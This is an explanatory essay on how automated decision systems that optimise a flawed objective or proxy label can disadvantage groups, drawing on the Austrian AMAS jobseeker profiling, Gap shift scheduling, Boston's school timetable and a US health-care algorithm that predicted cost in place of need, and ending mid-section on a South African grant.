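# How automated decision systems that optimise the wrong objective can deepen disadvantage over time

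## What an automated decision system optimises

An automated decision system is software that recommends or takes an action about a person or a place. Employment offices use such systems to allocate training, lenders to approve loans, hospitals to flag patients and police forces to plan patrols. Some systems apply rules written by officials, and others apply a model fitted to past records. Each has an objective, or utility function, which is the quantity its owners built it to maximise. The responsible institution also has a stated goal, which is what it says the decision is for. Objective misalignment occurs when the objective and the stated goal differ enough to change who gets what. Disadvantaged groups, meaning people who start with lower income, worse health, or less access or legal protection than others facing the same decision, tend to have most at stake. A small gap between the objective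 and the goal can also grow, because decisions affect the data and applications the system later receives.

### From data to action

In 2015, Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing AMAS, a system that sorts jobseekers by their chance of finding work. The stated goal was to spend a limited budget for training and job subsidies where it would achieve the most. *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system works.

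The data are thirteen characteristics of each jobseeker, among them gender, age, nationality, education, health, childcare duties and recent work history. AMAS finds past jobseekers with the same combination and uses the share of them who found work as the new jobseeker's score. It defines finding work in two ways: holding an unsubsidised job for at least three of the next seven months, or for at least six of the next twenty-four. A recorded outcome like this, which a model learns to predict, is called a label. The thresholds are the scores at which the decision changes. Jobseekers with at least a 66% chance on the short-term label go into the high group, those with less than a 25% chance on the long-term label go into the low group, and nearly everyone else goes into the middle group. A few fixed rules override the scores; for instance, nobody under 25 can be placed in the low group. The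 action is the support offered to each group. The AMS planned little support for the high group, cheaper outside counselling for the low group, and full access to its programmes only for the middle group, though caseworkers made the final decision.

The plan never reached national use. Austria's data protection authority stopped it in August 2020, after a pilot. Eurofound (2025), an EU agency, records that a federal court ruled on 1 September 2025 that AMAS did not breach European data protection law. By then the AMS had deleted everything connected with the system and, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, had no intention of reviving it.

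Everything up to the score is forecasting. A system that then chooses an action is prescriptive. The thresholds that turn scores into actions belong to this second step, although they look like part of the statistics. The same forecast can support opposite actions, and employment data cannot settle which is right. Most countries that profile jobseekers treat a poor score as an early warning and offer more help, whereas the AMS planned to move its costly programmes away from people with poor scores.

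Some decisions need only a forecast. In the standard example, the chance of rain is all you need to know to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because carrying one has no effect on the rain. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, looked for consequential decisions about people that need only a forecast and found none. A student with a high predicted risk of dropping out may be failing her courses, or she may be about to move to another city. The risk score is the same in both cases, but tutoring could help only in the first.

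### The objective as expected utility

Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, break any optimisation into decision variables (the options open to the decision-maker), constraints (such as a budget) and an objective, and they point out that writing down the objective already involves value judgements. The usual way to write it down is expected utility. For a person about whom the system holds data x, each possible action a gets the value

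EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a, x) · U(a, o)

where o runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | a, x) is the probability of an outcome if the system takes action a, and U(a, o) is a number for how good that combination is. The system picks the action with the largest sum. P is a matter of fact, which a model can get right or wrong. U is somebody's choice. P also has to be the probability *given the action*, and a forecast fitted to past records, like the AMAS score, does not supply that.

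Few systems calculate the expected payoff of a decision for each person. More often, they compare a predicted probability with a fixed threshold. Suppose a lender earns €200 on a loan that is repaid and loses €800 on one that is not. If p is the probability of repayment, lending has a higher expected payoff than refusing when 200p > 800(1 − p), which means p is above 0.8. If either amount changes, the threshold changes too, even if every applicant is as likely to repay as before. The calculation leaves out the harm a refusal does to the applicant.

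Now take three invented applicants for one place on a training course, and assume that the forecasts are exactly right.

| Applicant | Chance of work without the place | Chance of work with the place | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70% | 75% | 5 points |
| Ben | 40% | 52% | 12 points |
| Clara | 15% | 25% | 10 points |

A city that pays its course provider for every participant who ends up in work has set U to 1 if the person on the course has a job and 0 otherwise. The expected utilities are 0.75 for Anna, 0.52 for Ben and 0.25 for Clara, so Anna gets the place, although she would probably have found work anyway. An employment office that wants as many of the three as possible in work adds up all their chances instead. The expected number of jobs is 1.30 if Anna gets the place, 1.37 if Ben does and 1.35 if Clara does, so the office picks Ben. Both objectives are reasonable contract terms,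 and both decisions use the same perfect forecasts.

Both also count a job for Clara the same as a job for Anna. Welfare weights can instead make a gain to one person count more than the same gain to another. Clara gets the place if a job for her counts more than 1.2 times as much as a job for Ben. At 1.5 times, for example, her weighted gain is 15 points against Ben's 12.

Public bodies usually have several goals at once. In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) write these goals as a main objective plus a weighted sum of social statistics, such as the change in women's unemployment. They add that the official who chooses the algorithm is rarely the caseworker who signs off each recommendation, and that if caseworkers can freely overrule the algorithm, the official has no control over which objective the agency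 pursues.

### Wrong objective, wrong forecast, wrong policy

Complaints about automated decisions often mix up three faults: the system optimises the wrong objective, its predictions are inaccurate, or it carries out a bad policy as intended. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the complaint would go away if the predictions were perfect.

Better accuracy would mostly fix the sepsis tool made by Epic, a large American health-software company. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hardly anyone objects to finding it early. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues report that hundreds of US hospitals adopted the tool before a 2021 study measured an AUC of 0.63, after which Epic stopped selling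 the one-size-fits-all version.

Even perfect forecasts would not have fixed the Austrian plan. The AMS wanted its programmes to go where they would make the most difference, and it used a person's chance of finding work as a proxy, a measurable stand-in, for that difference. It reasoned that people in the low group were too far from the labour market to benefit much. Eppel and colleagues tested this by reconstructing the groups for people unemployed between 2014 and 2017, matching programme participants with similar non-participants, and comparing how many held unsubsidised jobs three years later. Temporary jobs in public and non-profit enterprises raised that share by 5.6 percentage points in the low group and 4.4 in the middle group. Subsidies for courses on the open market raised it by 6.5 and 5.7 points. Only training that the AMS bought from outside providers helped the middle group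 more, raising the share by 4.5 points, compared with 2.3 in the low group.

The results for wage subsidies are harder to interpret because they depend on how many of the subsidised jobs would have existed anyway. If none would have, the gains were 23.9 points in the low group and 18.3 in the middle group. If all would have, the gains were close to zero in both. The study is observational, uses a close copy of AMAS with slightly different thresholds, and compares effects per participant, not per euro. Still, it tests the assumption behind the whole reallocation, and that assumption fails for most programmes. The best-known case of this type is an American health-care algorithm that ranked patients by predicted cost instead of need.

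The third fault can occur without any technical failure. In 2015 Mount St. Mary's University in Maryland surveyed its first-year students to find those at risk of dropping out. According to The New Republic's *This university compares at-risk students to cuddly bunnies*, the purpose was to encourage them to leave before the university would have to report them as drop-outs. WBEZ's *Mount St. Mary’s president resigns in the wake of “bunnies” comment* reports that the president, Simon Newman, planned to invite 20 to 25 students to leave within the first weeks, with a refund. A more accurate survey would have made this worse. You could also call it objective misalignment, since a retention rate is supposed to reflect how well a university keeps its students. Which description fits depends on whose goal you take as the standard, because the survey served the president's goal but not the university's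 stated purpose of educating its students.

AMAS has drawn all three complaints. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, applied the published model to young jobseekers in Vienna and found that it misclassified more than 30% of them. It also tended to put women wrongly into the high group, which gets little help. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, found that being female lowered a person's score in the published model by 0.14. Both findings can hold, because a model can lower women's scores and still overestimate their chances. The AMS defended the lower score as a realistic picture of a harsh labour market. But Allhutter and colleagues object mainly to the policy of treating unemployment as a property of individuals and rationing help under austerity, which neither better data nor a better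 proxy would resolve.

### The same error, different costs

An error rate gives every mistake the same weight, but some mistakes do much more harm than others. Economists often model the value of money with a logarithm, so that each extra euro matters less the more you have. On that assumption, wrongly taking €1,000 from someone with €2,000 does more than thirteen times the harm of taking it from someone with €20,000. This calculation leaves out the knock-on effects. A household without savings to cover the rent until the mistake is corrected may fall into arrears or lose its home, and a refund six months later doesn't undo that.

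Legal help affects how long a mistaken decision lasts. Someone who understands the decision and can pay for advice may get it reversed in weeks, while someone without that understanding or money may live with it for years. So two groups with identical error rates can suffer quite different harm.

A system can also be tuned to the institution's own losses. In the jobseeker case, Achterhold and colleagues note that an overly pessimistic forecast makes the agency pay for help the person did not need, while an overly optimistic one leaves a jobseeker without needed help. An agency that tunes its system to its own budget will try hardest to avoid overly pessimistic forecasts.

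### Decisions that repeat

So far the setting has been static, meaning that the people and the data are given and the system chooses once. In a dynamic setting, each decision changes the situation in which the system makes the next one. Tschiatschek and colleagues model this by making a person's next state depend on their present state and on the treatment the caseworker applies. The objective then needs a horizon, which is the length of time over which effects count. Refusing someone a training place saves money over a one-year horizon but may look expensive over ten.

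A feedback loop arises when decisions alter the data or the people that later decisions depend on. Wang and colleagues give the example of a hiring algorithm that performs poorly for one group because few of its members appear in the training data. If members of that group notice and stop applying, the next version has even fewer examples to learn from. Sometimes a decision changes the outcome being predicted, as when a higher interest rate makes a borrower less likely to repay. Researchers call this performative prediction.

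Drift is a change in the population or its circumstances after the system was designed. It can come from outside the system. The online lender Upstart, for example, acknowledges that its models may stop predicting loan performance well in a bad economy. Drift can also come from the system's own decisions, as in the hiring example. Retraining on fresh data may then make things worse, because the fresh data reflect the earlier mistakes.

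### Kerr, Goodhart and automated decisions

Concern about rewarding the wrong thing predates this software. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, a catalogue of organisations that reward one behaviour but want another. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but promote people for their publications. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that this is often less foolish than it looks, because organisations frequently have to serve two contradictory goals, and rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a workable way to do so. A gap between a software system's objective and its stated goal may likewise be a deliberate compromise. The comparison is imperfect, because an optimiser gives no weight to anything outside its objective, whereas a lecturer who cares about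 teaching can go on doing it unrewarded.

Also in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that monetary statistics stopped being reliable once central banks steered by them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives his original wording, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse under pressure "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's measure was fine until somebody relied on it, whereas Kerr's organisations chose a poor one from the start. A decision system can have either problem. The AMAS proxy had Kerr's, and failed without any pressure or gaming.

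Goodhart's law applies to machine learning because training a model means optimising a measure as far as possible. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, argue that this makes the old risks of metrics more severe. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, model a predictor trained on unmanipulated data about people who later alter their data, at some cost, to get a better score. Standard fitting methods then err by a predictable amount. For some kinds of cost, they can correct this error by testing each candidate model against the manipulation it would provoke.

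Gaming is only part of the problem. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) contains formal results suggesting that a strong form of the law, in which pursuing the proxy does active harm, may hold for almost any algorithm that changes a complex environment, whether or not it uses machine learning.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, use the economics of contracts to explain the gap between the objective a designer specifies and the one the designer intends. Nobody can write a contract that covers every circumstance, so the parties leave parts of it open and expect to renegotiate when they know more or to have a court settle what is missing. The designer of an objective can't cover every circumstance either, because some did not occur to anyone and others are too hard to put into code.

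## What is lost when a goal becomes a formula

No objective can cover everything, so whoever writes one has to choose what to include. Suppose a city wants better public transport for residents without cars. Before software can plan routes, someone has to decide which options it may consider, which effects count and for whom, how to trade those effects off, and which requirements are fixed. Laufer and colleagues find value judgements in all these choices, including the ones that look purely technical.

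### From the goal to the objective

The list of options the software can choose from is easy to overlook. Software that can only move buses between routes will never recommend lower fares or a bigger budget, however much either would help. The list also determines which decisions the software treats as connected. Laufer and colleagues give the example of an authority that sets road tolls and, separately, decides how many lanes to reserve for cars with several passengers. The toll affects how many people drive, and therefore how useful the reserved lanes are, so two decisions that each look optimal alone can work badly together.

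Next, someone has to choose what to count. A shirt company that minimises the cost of its cloth may end up buying from a dangerous factory. You can't tell from the formula whether the company carelessly overlooked the conditions there or knew about them and left them out on purpose. Whose interests count depends partly on who takes part in the decision. A board without union members may pay spare earnings out as dividends, while a board with them might raise wages, but neither includes the people who live downstream of the company's factory.

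A formula has to put several effects on one scale. If a new bus route saves 1,000 commuters two minutes each but adds half an hour to each of 20 hospital patients' journeys, the route comes out ahead in a plain sum, with 2,000 minutes saved and 600 lost. Travel data cannot show whether a plain sum is the right way to combine these effects.

When a designer treats a value as a constraint instead of including it in the objective, the system has no incentive to exceed the minimum. If a city hires a contractor to maximise profit while running at least ten buses a day through a poor district, the contractor will probably run ten, even if an eleventh would cost very little. A public agency that maximises access within a fixed budget might run many more. Both arrangements account for access and thrift, but Laufer and colleagues argue that they can produce very different services. It can also be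 a mistake to make a value the only objective, since a carmaker that maximised safety alone would do best by keeping its cars parked.

The designer also has to make the problem measurable and solvable. A transport model may represent a bus only by its capacity, route and fuel level. If the problem is still too hard, engineers often replace it with an easier one that has a similar answer. This is usually sensible, but the solution is then optimal for the simplified problem, and not necessarily for the original. Calling a decision optimal doesn't justify it by itself, because a designer can make any decision optimal by ruling out enough alternatives and choosing the objective to suit.

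### When the official and the caseworker want different things

An official may choose the objective, but caseworkers can overrule the recommendations. Tschiatschek and colleagues used simulations to test how much this matters. They turned a standard dataset of Boston house prices into yes-or-no decisions and trained a model that balanced accuracy against two social aims, one concerning race and the other local tax rates. The simulated official gave these aims weights of 0.5 and 0.25. A wide range of other weights changed at most 1% of the decisions. Caseworkers who overrule one recommendation in a hundred may therefore be acting unintentionally on quite different priorities from the official's.

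In another simulation, caseworkers corrected the model's recommendations to match recorded outcomes, as an experienced person relying on past results might. The more they corrected, the worse the decisions served the social aims, because the records were biased. Even caseworkers who share the official's aims can miss them, since balancing each local caseload does not necessarily balance the whole population. When the researchers simulated this, one social measure improved and the other got worse. No real caseworkers took part, so it is hard to say how often any of this happens in practice.

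Caseworkers should not necessarily defer to the software, because they may know things about a person that the data leave out, and the official's objective may be wrong. In interviews for *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), 14 participants (70%) suggested that algorithms meant different things to people depending on their goals. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes an agency whose caseworkers complained of too little power. They had to collect information about children for an assessment algorithm called CANS, which then took away their discretion over the decisions. Most caseworkers in the field quit within two years, and the tool led inexperienced staff to believe that they were being objective. Caseworkers in that position can't be relied on to protect whatever the objective leaves out.

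### What happens to the values left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this question mathematically. In its model, people care about L attributes of the world, and a state s lists the level of each one. True value, U(s), rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so once all the resources are in use, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum level. The designer gives the system a proxy objective that covers only J of the L attributes (J < L), and the system keeps improving it for as long as it can.

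Their first theorem is that if the system settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the system could give up a little of it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective. That would increase the system's score, so the state wouldn't be final.

Suppose a city splits a budget of 100 between commuter trains (a) and local buses (b), so a + b = 100, and true value is √a + √b. The square roots mean that each extra unit spent on either service adds less value than the one before. At the start, a = 36 and b = 64, so true value is 6 + 8 = 14. A system that maximises a alone moves the whole budget into trains. Suppose also that a disadvantaged group gets 80% of the value of the buses and 20% of the value of the trains.

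| Trains (a) | Buses (b) | True value | Disadvantaged group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 64 | 14.00 | 7.60 | 6.40 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.14 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| 64 | 36 | 14.00 | 6.40 | 7.60 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.65 | 4.43 | 8.22 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 |

True value starts at 14, rises slightly, then falls to 10. An official who checked early would conclude that the system was working. When *a* reaches 64, true value is back at exactly 14 but the two groups have swapped places, which an official who checked only the total would miss. The disadvantaged group loses from the first step and ends up with about a quarter of what it had. The split between groups is an addition to the model, which includes only one person's values.

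The theorem does not imply that the final state is worse than the first. If trains mattered three times as much, so that true value were 3√a + √b, moving everything into trains would raise true value from 26 to 30. The loss also depends on the floor. If the law guaranteed buses at least 30 units, the system would stop at a = 70 and b = 30, where the original true value is 13.84. Like the contractor with its ten buses a day, the system would provide only the required minimum, but the city would lose far less.

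The second theorem gives the condition under which the loss can grow without limit. For any level of true value u, however bad, maximising the proxy eventually takes true value to u or lower, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every objective that omits something if, and only if, the set of possible states worth at least u is compact for every u. Compactness here loosely means that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or bad. In the train example the loss stops at 4, because the buses can't go below zero.

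The set of possible states worth at least u is compact, so one of those states has the highest proxy score in the set. From that state, the system can still raise the score by shifting a bit more from the omitted attribute to one that the proxy counts. Any state with a higher score is worth less than u, and a system that keeps raising its score must end up in such a state. Without compactness, the score could rise forever while true value kept returning to an acceptable level.

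Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that updating the objective along the way doesn't help in the worst case. A system that is free to waste resources could wreck an attribute omitted from its objective for a tiny gain between any two reviews, so the only safe move is to switch it off at once. They therefore assume an efficient system, which sacrifices omitted attributes only as far as its objective benefits. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the true value gained per unit of resource spent on it, (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ). If the objective covers the J most sensitive attributes and gives each the weight it has in true value, then near the starting point every improvement in the proxy is a real improvement. The designer has to change the objective before the system leaves that region.

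In the example, the sensitivities at the start are 1/12 for trains and 1/16 for buses, so maximising trains is the right objective until the train budget reaches 50. Suppose an official reviews the system after every 10 units of movement and switches the objective to whichever service is then more sensitive. The train budget goes from 36 to 46 to 56, then back to 46, and true value stays above 14.1, which is much better than 10. But the official has to be able to see what is happening to the buses and stop the system in time. If buses are missing from the objective because nobody measures their value, the official has little evidence to judge by. Even an official who could measure total value perfectly would approve the move to 50, and the disadvantaged group would lose some of what it had.

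Another fix is to forbid the system from changing anything its objective omits. Any gain on the proxy is then a real gain, but in the example the system could change nothing, since trains can only grow at the expense of buses. Combining the two methods works better. At each review, the designer lets the system trade off only the most and least sensitive attributes and freezes the rest, and true value rises to its maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that both parts would be hard to build.

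In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report an objection from Neth that the theorems cover only objectives that omit an attribute entirely. Many real objectives include everything people care about, but only crudely. Cross and colleagues show that these can also fail badly. In one example, a railway controller's values match the humans' in three of four possible switch settings but rank the fourth, a crash, above all the others. Such results prove that a disastrous objective can pass a strict check, but not that most imperfect objectives are disastrous.

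Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that most known cases of systems exploiting a flawed objective have been harmless, and that designers could usually fix them by changing the objective. In their own model, catastrophe requires an extremely capable optimiser, and limiting its capability by the right amount gives good results. In the train example, too, a system that could get only to a = 50 would do better than one that got to 100. Systems that set staff schedules and school timetables are far from unlimited optimisers, and people can overrule them. For these systems, the theorems are better read as a warning about the direction in which optimisation pushes than as a forecast of the outcome.

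### Scheduling shop workers

Many shops use software to decide who works when. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes how the clothing chain Gap did it. The finance department forecast each store's sales, the operations department turned the forecast into a budget of staff hours, and a program filled those hours with people who had said they were available. Such programs generally divide the hours that full-time staff don't use among many part-timers. The aim is to cover expected sales with as little paid time as possible. Gap's store managers could change the schedule by hand, but if they went over their budgeted hours, an email to the whole district highlighted their store in red.

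This calculation includes the worker's availability but none of their other interests. Laufer and colleagues observe that workforce optimisation often assumes employers can allocate staff time freely. In a 2016 survey of US residents that Williams and colleagues cite, 80% of hourly workers said their hours changed from week to week, by an average of 38% of their usual hours, and 40% knew their schedule a week or less ahead. In another survey, 87% of retail workers aged 26 to 32 had fluctuating hours, with an average swing of 48%. Swings like that make it hard to budget, arrange childcare, attend classes or hold a second job, and some of those are ways out of low-paid work.

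At Gap, changes in the number of customers explained only 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours, although retailers tend to blame customer demand. Store managers attributed much of the rest to headquarters, which changed deliveries and promotions at short notice and sent executives on visits that took many hours to prepare for. Giving the software a better objective would not have removed those causes.

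From November 2015 to August 2016, 28 Gap stores around San Francisco and Chicago took part in a trial of steadier schedules. Nine stores were controls. In the other 19, managers standardised shift times, tried to give each person the same shifts every week, and informally promised a core group at least 20 hours. Staff could swap shifts through an app, and 13 of the stores received extra staff hours where sales data suggested they would pay off. Gap had already told all its US stores to publish schedules two weeks ahead and to stop using on-call shifts. The scheduling program kept running, and managers applying the new practices overrode some or all of its schedules more often than not.

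The trial raised median sales by 7% and sales per hour of labour by 5%. A later analysis in *Management Science* found a smaller effect on sales. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* reports that this analysis found a 5.1% productivity gain, made up of 3.3% more sales and a 1.8% saving in labour. The trial was small and the managers were volunteers. Three of the 19 stores had helped develop the package and were not randomly assigned. It is also not possible to tell which part of the package caused the gains.

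Workers gained less than the headline suggests. Their schedules became somewhat steadier, with 41% of shifts changing after publication in weeks with the new practices, compared with 46% in other weeks. But they were scheduled for slightly fewer hours, an average of 16.6 a week compared with 17.7, although about half the part-timers wanted more.

The software's objective left out the workers' need for steady hours and pay, as well as harms to Gap itself, such as losing experienced staff and having nobody on the floor who knew where things were. The theorems assume limited resources, so increasing what the objective counts eventually reduces what it omits, though not necessarily at first. In these stores, steadier schedules and higher sales went together, so there was room to improve both, but only up to a point. A retailer that adds staff turnover and lost sales to its formula will offer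 only as much stability as is profitable, and guaranteeing everyone a decent number of hours may not be. Even profitable stability was hard to get adopted. Gap cut its notice period from two weeks to ten days when the study ended, and HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds* reported that the company had not committed to stable scheduling.

### Boston's school start times

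School districts save money by using the same bus for several schools, which works only if the schools start at different times. Choosing those times is hard. *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (2019), the research paper on Boston's plan, warns that the usual improvised timetables can be expensive, unfair and bad for students' health, partly because teenagers need to sleep later. Boston had not changed its timetable in decades. In 2017 researchers at MIT, who had already helped the city take 50 buses off the road, built a tool to design a new one.

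Their objective was much broader than Gap's. INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies* says that community feedback determined the criteria, and that the tool looked for timetables on the efficiency frontier, where you can't improve one criterion without making another worse. Equity was an explicit aim. Arthur Delarue, one of the researchers, lists in *Media Coverage* a 2020 article about the project with a headline describing an algorithm to "Save Schools Money and Improve Equity". The Boston School Committee approved the new timetable unanimously. Parents, community groups and city councillors objected, and the district shelved the plan two weeks after the vote, according to UVA Darden, the University of Virginia business school where Delarue now works.

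The objective seems to have left out, or given too little weight to, the disruption caused by the change itself. A family that has arranged its jobs and childcare around an 8:30 start has to rearrange them when the school moves to 7:30, even if the new timetable is fairer overall. Parents with little control over their working hours, like many of the shop workers above, would probably find it hardest to adapt. This is an inference, since INFORMS says only that the plan failed "for a number of reasons". The protests don't prove that the new timetable was worse than the old one, because the families who complain loudest are not always those with the most to lose. Shelving the new timetable also left the old one's problems in place.

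The theorems barely apply to this case. The new timetable never took effect, so no system kept driving down an omitted value month after month. The theorems also assume a single true measure of value, U, which the objective only partly captures, but people in Boston disagreed about what U should be.

When San Francisco asked for help in December 2020, Delarue and two colleagues took a different approach. They used a rougher estimate of bus costs, which cut the time to produce a timetable from 30 minutes to tens of seconds. School officials could then select their own constraints in a spreadsheet and see what was possible. By April 2021 the district had settled on three start times, which save it nearly $5.5 million a year. A survey of elementary-school parents and staff a year after the change suggested that most approved. San Francisco also had advantages that Boston lacked. A new state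 law required later starts, and classes were online because of the pandemic, so the district could start from scratch. Still, its officials did roughly what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend, revising the objective as they saw the results, and they did so before the timetable affected any families.

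## Predicting a measurable substitute for need

An objective can include the right thing and still measure it badly. Agencies that ration care or money usually say they want to help the people who need it most, but databases don't record need directly. The designer has to substitute a recorded label, such as hospital spending, bank deposits or a court order. Label bias occurs when the label misstates what it represents more for one group than for another.

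### Need multiplied by access

What a hospital spends on a patient depends on how ill she is, but also on how much of the care she needs she actually gets. A simple way to write this is

C = N × A

where N is the cost of all the care she needs in a year, A is the share of it that she receives, and C is the spending on record.

Suppose two equally ill patients, Dora and Ewa, each need €10,000 of care. Dora lives near a clinic, trusts her doctor and gets 90% of the care she needs. Ewa works shifts, has no car and gets 60%. Their recorded spending is €9,000 and €6,000. If a care programme admits everyone with predicted spending above €8,000, Dora gets in and Ewa doesn't. Dora would get in with any need above €8,889 (8,000 ÷ 0.9), but Ewa would have to need more than €13,333 (8,000 ÷ 0.6), which is 50% higher.

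The model predicts exactly what the hospital spends, €9,000 on one woman and €6,000 on the other. A less accurate model might treat them more fairly. If its inputs showed how ill the women were but nothing about their access to care, it would predict the average, €7,500, for both. Adding last year's spending improves the forecast, partly by showing who gets less care. This can happen even if the model has no data on patients' race or income.

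### The health-care algorithm

American hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the medical records of primary-care patients at a large academic hospital, along with the scores that one widely used tool gave them between 2013 and 2015. The sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. All were insured, so a lack of cover cannot explain the results.

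A score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme, and a score above the 55th triggered a prompt for the patient's doctor to consider it. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. Based on earlier studies, the difference in diabetes severity alone implies a 30% difference in mortality.

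Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to express this gap in terms of places on the programme. They replaced White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatic referrals rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase is better read as a measure of the gap than as a forecast of whom a better tool would select, because the simulation never replaces a White patient with a sicker White one.

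The label was the patient's total medical spending in the coming year. The inputs, taken from the previous year's insurance claims, included diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, but not race. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome regardless of group. This one was roughly calibrated for cost. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked the score only against its label would therefore have passed it.

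Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same costs because the health system spent less on them at the same level of illness. They cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific conditions. The system spent less on specialists and inpatient surgery for Black patients, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work and childcare make it harder for poorer patients to get care, and that distrust and doctors' own biases also play a part, but their data cannot separate these causes. Under the crude assumption that need is proportional to the number of conditions, the formula puts Black patients' access at the cut-off at about 79% of White patients' (3.8 ÷ 4.8).

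Predicting cost made some sense, because spending data are easy to get and the programmes aim partly to save money. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. But finding expensive patients is not the same as saving money. The evidence that Obermeyer and colleagues cite suggests that these programmes don't reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent medical crises, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up. So even a hospital that cared only about money would have had a better label, namely the part of the cost that the programme might avoid.

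### Changing only the label

Obermeyer and colleagues tested this by training three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
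|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models are fairly close in accuracy, and a developer could defend any of them, but the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first model to the last. The avoidable-cost model is better than the total-cost model at predicting the spending that the programme could prevent, and it also selects about 50% more Black patients.

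Doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Drawing patients at random from each score band, at the same enrolment rates, would have given 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. Picking the patients with the most predicted conditions within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

A count of chronic conditions can also understate need, because a condition enters the record only after someone diagnoses it. A patient with poor access to care may have more illnesses than her record shows. If this happens more often to Black patients, the true gap was wider than the recorded 4.8 to 3.8, and a model trained on diagnoses would close only part of it.

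When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the tool's maker, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients nationwide. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the maker then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The maker planned to build on this in a future version. The 84% reduction comes from an experiment, so we cannot infer from it how much the tools in hospitals have improved.

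Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, review seven disputed health algorithms and warn that models trained on spending may still give disadvantaged groups too little care. They also discuss some lung-cancer models that predict how many years of life a person would gain from screening. Black Americans have a lower average life expectancy, which researchers attribute to factors such as income and where people live. A model may therefore give a Black smoker a lower score because of disadvantages unrelated to whether the scan works. Years of life gained is a very direct measure of benefit, but using it can still carry past disadvantage into decisions about who is screened.

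Forcing the tool to select every group at the same rate does not make up for a poor label. Coots and colleagues use data from a large lung-screening trial in which 74% of Black participants and 62% of White participants had an estimated cancer risk above the recommended 2% threshold. Lowering the selection rate for Black people to 62% would deny scans to some who could expect to benefit from them.

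### Bank deposits as income

The same problem can arise without machine learning. In May 2020 South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant for adults who had no income during the pandemic. It now pays R370 a month to people whose monthly income is no more than R624, which is below the country's food poverty line of R855.

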